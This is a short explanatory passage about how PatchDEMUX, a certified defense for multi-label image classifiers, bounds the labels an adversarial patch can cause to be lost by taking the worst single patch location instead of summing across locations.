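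A single patch can occupy only one location, so counting every uncertified label as lost would overstate the damage. Suppose a patch on the left could make the classifier miss the bus and a patch on the right could make it miss the dog, but no patch in a single location could do both. PatchDEMUX counts the labels at risk for each patch location and uses the highest count, so its bound here allows for one lost label instead of two.
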